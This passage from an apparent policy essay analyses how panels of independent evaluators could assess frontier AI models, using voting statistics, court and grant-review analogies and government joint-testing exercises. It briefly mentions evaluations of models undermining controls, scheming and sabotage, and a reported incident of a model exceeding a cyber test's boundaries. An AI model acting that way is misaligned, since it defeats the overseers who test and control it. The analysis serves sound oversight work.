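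The costs can be put into the example. Compared with majority voting, the veto stops another 9.6 per cent of dangerous models and blocks another 38.4 per cent of safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, the veto is better when:

$$0.1 \times 0.096 \times D > 0.9 \times 0.384 \times S$$

Here *D* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *S* is the harm from blocking a safe one. The veto is better if *D* is more than 36 times *S*. A ratio that high seems plausible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since a developer can retest a blocked model but nobody can undo an outbreak. It is much less plausible for a model that sometimes gives poor financial advice.

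Voting is also the wrong way to handle some findings. If one evaluator breaks into a hardened network with a model's help, the model has that ability even if two other evaluators fail. When each of three evaluators independently has a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden ability, at least one finds it 78.4 per cent of the time, but a majority finds it only 35.2 per cent of the time. A panel should therefore accept any discovery that others can reproduce, and keep voting or averaging for questions of judgement, such as how likely a real attacker is to succeed.

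### When evaluators share mistakes

AI evaluators often use the same question sets and learned their trade in the same places, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely their errors match. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If each evaluator's estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* estimates has the variance:

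$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{1 + (n - 1)r}{n}$$

The formula comes from adding the *n* separate variances to the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between pairs of evaluators, each equal to *r*σ², then dividing by *n*². With three evaluators and *r* = 0.5, the variance is two-thirds of a single evaluator's. These three evaluators therefore reduce the variance as much as 1.5 independent ones would, because 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5. As *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent evaluators approaches 1/*r*.

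| Correlation of errors | 2 evaluators | 3 evaluators | 10 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If equally accurate evaluators have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of their results is no more accurate than averaging the results of two independent evaluators. A tenth evaluator would add too little to be worth paying for, but a second one with different methods could help a lot. If each evaluator's error variance is σ², the average of two has a variance of 0.75σ². Replacing one with an evaluator whose variance is 50 per cent higher but whose errors are uncorrelated with the other's lowers the variance of the average to 0.625σ².

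Shared mistakes weaken a veto more than they weaken a majority vote. Suppose that half the time the three evaluators in the earlier example follow the same reasoning, and are therefore right or wrong together. The share of cases the majority gets right falls from 89.6 to 84.8 per cent. The share of dangerous models that get past the veto rises from 0.8 to 10.4 per cent, 13 times as many.

No estimate of *r* for AI evaluators seems to have been published, but a public body could measure it by giving two evaluators the same 100 models, whose hidden flaws it already knows. If each evaluator missed 20 and their mistakes were independent, they should have about 4 misses in common. If they had 12 in common, the correlation would be 0.5. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, mixed into routine work where possible so that evaluators do not know which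 cases are tests. They intend the tests to check individual competence, but giving several evaluators the same cases would also reveal shared blind spots.

### Judges who sit together

Members of a panel also influence one another. Judges on US federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three, and each sits with different colleagues over time, so researchers can see whether a judge's votes change depending on who else is on the panel.

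In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (1997), Richard Revesz found that in environmental cases at the federal appeals court in Washington, the party of the presidents who had appointed a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the party of the judge's own appointing president. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) found similar effects in many other areas of law. Judges voted more moderately when they sat with two appointees of the other party, and more predictably along party lines when all three judges were appointees of the same party. The exceptions were abortion and the death penalty, where judges seemed to vote according to their own convictions regardless of their colleagues.

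In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), Boyd, Epstein and Martin compared similar cases and judges in 13 areas of law. They found a clear difference between male and female judges only in sex discrimination cases, where men were about 10 percentage points less likely to side with the person alleging discrimination. Men were significantly more likely to side with that person when a woman sat on the panel.

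Boyd, Epstein and Martin think female judges gave their colleagues useful information about discrimination. But a male judge who only wanted to avoid a dissent would have voted the same way, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from the voting record. The difference matters because conformity makes a panel look more certain without the gain in accuracy that information shared in discussion can bring.

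A joint report signed by three evaluators could contain anything from three independent judgements to one evaluator's judgement that the other two simply accepted. As in a handover between evaluators, each should record its conclusion before it sees the others' work. They could then discuss their differences and publish both the original conclusions and any changes. Readers would benefit from the discussion and could still see how much the evaluators had agreed before it.

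### Grant reviewers

Research funders often ask several experts to score the same proposal, so they have better data on agreement than courts do. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two scores for the same application were no more alike, on average, than two scores for different applications. The reviewers also disagreed about how many weaknesses should lead to a given score. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers had to separate good proposals from very good ones, which is harder than screening out bad ones.

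Other studies found more agreement, though often not much. Many report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund.

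Averaging can do a lot with weak but real agreement. If a single reviewer's score has an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the average of three has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of ten has 0.81:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.3}{1 + 2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.56 \qquad \frac{10 \times 0.3}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.81$$

If a single reviewer's score has an intraclass correlation of zero, as Pier, Brauer and colleagues found, the average of any number of reviewers' scores will also have a reliability of zero. Reviewers who share a prejudice will also agree, so high reliability does not prove accuracy.

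Agreement between reviewers also depends on the quality of the proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. More expertise did not improve agreement. Chance may explain some of the gap between poorer and top-scoring applications. If two people each picked a fifth of the applications at random, they would agree on about 80 per cent of those the first had rejected and 20 per cent of those the first had picked. AI evaluators could likewise report high overall agreement because they all pass the many obviously harmless models. Their agreement on models that at least one of them considers dangerous would be more informative.

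In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of discussion by having four panels score the same applications. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with each other, but the panels' scores were further apart. Similarly, discussing proposals in pairs did not make the AI safety researchers in *TASTE* agree more with the other pair.

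*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports more encouraging results from this European Union programme, where experts, usually in groups of three, agreed well even before they met and gave separate scores close to the final consensus. But it also cites earlier studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable.

Funders may have little control over how much their reviewers disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed slightly less, and several other factors were related to disagreement, but most effects were small. A regulator probably could not get an independent-minded panel to evaluate AI models just by choosing people with varied backgrounds. Having evaluators use different tests and sources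 of evidence seems more promising.

### Panels and divisions of labour

Several evaluators hired to test the same model may work as a panel, all answering the same question. They may also divide the work, so that each answers a different question and nobody checks anybody else's answer.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors mostly have a division of labour, as the descriptions from OpenAI, Apollo Research and Transluce make clear.

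| Assessor | Its question | Closest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their own alignment or OpenAI's controls, and would anyone notice? | METR on training and monitoring |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did existing checks miss? | Apollo on training |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Apollo on what tests can bring out |
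| Goodfire | What can the inside of a model reveal that would help OpenAI monitor and debug training? | METR, if both study the same run |

Apollo has broken its question into four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes. One is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion. METR will search a training run for bad behaviour, so it could help assess this claim too. If OpenAI asked both to judge the claim for the same run, using the same records, it would get two evaluators' judgements on an important question at little extra cost.

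OpenAI also divided the work on earlier models. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattack. The US and UK government institutes did the same when they evaluated OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Their evaluation was called joint, but they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute.

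Dividing the work makes sense when evaluators are scarce. For example, four areas of risk might each contain one hidden flaw, and each of four evaluators might have an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw in the area they study. If they take one area each, they find 3.2 of the four flaws on average. If all four study the same area, they almost certainly find that flaw but miss the other three. However, when only one evaluator checks each area, the chance of finding all four flaws is only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). Two evaluators in each area would raise that chance to 85 per cent, if their mistakes were independent.

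The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September 2026 asks developers to embed several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the developer's employees. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity. If developers did as the letter asks, those three organisations would probably get more work, but they would also face more public disagreement.

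A developer could meet the first request by using one organisation per area, as OpenAI largely has. The second request would then have little effect, because there would be few conclusions to compare. The letter would be stronger if it asked for at least two evaluators on the same question in the areas of greatest risk. Evaluators would also need permission to see one another's evidence. Without it, they could report that they disagreed but not explain why.

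The Frontier Model Forum notes that the few organisations that could sit on a panel often design their research differently. This makes their results harder to compare, but it should also make their errors less correlated. For cyberattack capabilities, Irregular and AISI could form a panel of two. They would have no majority if they disagreed, so someone would have to decide in advance whether one objection was enough to block a model. If one was enough, and each evaluator was right 80 per cent of the time with independent errors, the panel would pass 4 per cent of dangerous models and block 36 per cent of safe ones.

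### Facts and their interpretation

Buck, a writer at Redwood Research, distinguishes two jobs that people often group together as third-party risk assessment. Fact generation means producing new evidence, for example by testing a model's dangerous abilities. Evidence analysis means judging what the available facts imply about risk, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models. Buck argues that the two jobs require different skills and that one organisation need not do both.

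This separation would allow a cheaper kind of panel, in which one evaluator runs an expensive cyber test and three independently judge what the results imply. The analysts would need the records but not the model itself. Any disagreement would come from interpretation, because they would all have the same records. But they would also share any errors in those records, so if the developer supplied most of the evidence, or the test was faulty, even careful analysts could all reach the same wrong conclusion.

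### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have come closest to testing models as a panel. An international network of these institutes has published three joint exercises, all meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model was safe to release.

In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same three public benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the teams met every week and recorded choices such as how random and how long the model's answers could be, which let them discuss how these choices had affected the results. The institutes worked as a real panel, but the model was public and the tests covered harmless subjects.

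Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that in the next exercise, reviewers grading a model's answers still found room for interpretation, even within one language and with detailed guides.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cyber strand, in which the UK, the European Union's AI Office and Australia first ran two open models on the same two sets of hacking tasks with the same settings. They then divided the work, each changing different settings to see which ones mattered.

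The choice of test made a very large difference, while most of the settings made little. One of the models solved about two-thirds of the tasks in Intercode and about a tenth of those in Cybench. If two competent evaluators had each used a different one of these tests, they could have given very different accounts of the same model.

Chance also affected the results. In ten attempts at each Intercode task, one model both succeeded and failed on 57 per cent of the tasks, and the other did so on 49 per cent. Equally skilled and lenient evaluators would often have got different results if each had made only one attempt. Five attempts removed most of the uncertainty that ten could. Panels should therefore settle the number of attempts before they interpret a disagreement.

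The exercise also turned up an example of correlated error. An automated search of the Intercode records found that in about half the runs the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. In almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks, it tried and failed to use the internet. Some of those tasks may have been hard because of the test environment, not the model's limits. If so, a fourth or fifth institute with the same set-up would have made the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

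The number of participants can also overstate how many separate judgements went into a result. Nine governments or their institutes took part in the agent exercise. Singapore ran the main tests for the exercise's other strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while France and South Korea ran variations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise, but found no record of Kenya or Canada running any. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but the leading institutes' tools scored the results. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's institute, which was best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the judges. Reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and Canada or Kenya may have chosen their roles.

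### A second panel for contested findings

Another way to limit the cost is to call in more evaluators only after a dispute. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan for IVOs, a company could formally challenge a finding on technical grounds, and a "skilled IVO panel", which could be a single organisation, would examine it. The fund administrator would choose the panel from designated IVOs that had taken no part in the original review and pay it from a protected reserve. The panel would see only the parts of the record relevant to the dispute, and any issue it could not resolve would stay visible in the assessment record. The idea comes from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's power to order a financial firm to undergo an independent expert review at the firm's own expense.

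Such a panel would protect companies from bad findings, but it could make safety worse if only companies used it, because a company has no reason to challenge a favourable finding. Suppose the first evaluator and the second panel are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently, and the company challenges every objection:

- A dangerous model gets through if the first evaluator misses the danger (20 per cent), or if it objects and the panel wrongly overrules it (another 16 per cent). The total is 36 per cent, up from 20 per cent without challenges.
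- A safe model stays blocked only if both are wrong, which happens 4 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent.

A more accurate panel passes fewer dangerous models, but one that is right 95 per cent of the time still passes 24 per cent of them.

Someone else should therefore be able to send a favourable finding to the panel. Kalkar and colleagues allow additional assessments when there are documented reasons for concern, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto these assessments. A dissenting member of the evaluator's own staff, another evaluator or a government agency could supply those reasons. A panel could also require stronger evidence to overturn an objection than to uphold it.

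### Cost, delay, leaks and responsibility

Three full reviews cost about three times as much as one. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator adds as much as a third of an independent evaluator, and the third adds a sixth. The money might be better spent on an area of risk that has no outside evaluator.

Evaluators can work in parallel, but the panel has to wait for the slowest. If three evaluators each have an independent 90 per cent chance of finishing within ten days, the chance that all three will is only 73 per cent. Evaluators who share one connection to a model also slow one another down. A developer that added evaluators without extending the deadline or raising the usage limit could get three shallow reviews instead of one thorough one.

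Each additional evaluator could leak secrets or lose control of a test, and testing with lowered safeguards makes losing control a greater danger. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of the test configurations, the controls and the models' growing abilities. More evaluators would need more secure places to run such tests, and a test run in a poorly secured place could cause the sort of harm it was supposed to prevent.

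Evaluators may also try less hard if they expect others to catch what they miss. If three evaluators decide by majority vote, a drop in each one's accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent is enough to make them no better together than one diligent evaluator alone. Lost effort matters less if a flaw counts as found when any one of them finds it. Each one's chance of finding a flaw could then fall from 80 to about 42 per cent before the three together did worse than one diligent evaluator. Publishing each evaluator's findings under its own name would discourage free-riding, because readers could see who had missed a flaw that the others found.

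Using several evaluators also gives a developer more ways to avoid responsibility. After an incident, it could point out that three organisations had examined the model, even if none of them had examined the part that failed. Publishing which evaluator answered which question would make that excuse less convincing.

### Repeating a sample of reviews

Random repeat checks like those in Gujarat would give a regulator some of the benefit of a panel at a lower cost. If there are 20 reviews a year and a second evaluator repeats one in five, that adds four reviews. A panel of three for every model would add 40.

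Repeats would catch few dangerous models directly. If the first evaluator misses 20 per cent of them, and the second catches 80 per cent of those it happens to recheck, the share missed falls only to 16.8 per cent. The main benefit is the effect on the first evaluator. An evaluator that passed ten dangerous models through carelessness would have an 83 per cent chance of exposure:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2 \times 0.8)^{10} \approx 0.83$$

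That strongly deters an evaluator that expects to keep working for a long time, but ten dangerous models is a lot to release before anyone notices. For the gravest risks, repetition is a poor substitute for a second evaluator before launch.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check the quality of randomly chosen reviews, reviews with especially serious consequences and reviews that have drawn credible complaints. The body would accept each review, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments. Like inspections of company audits, these checks would look at how the work was done. An inspector who reads the file can find a conclusion that the evidence does not support, but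 is unlikely to discover a dangerous ability that nobody tested for. Finding that would require another evaluator to test the model again, preferably with different methods.

Evaluators are most likely to disagree about models close to a danger threshold, so the sample can include a larger share of those reviews. If 4 of the 20 models were close to a threshold, a second evaluator could repeat all four reviews before release, and two of the other 16 at random. This would add six reviews, or 30 per cent. The random repeats would still be needed, because without them an evaluator could avoid a check by describing a borderline model as clearly safe.
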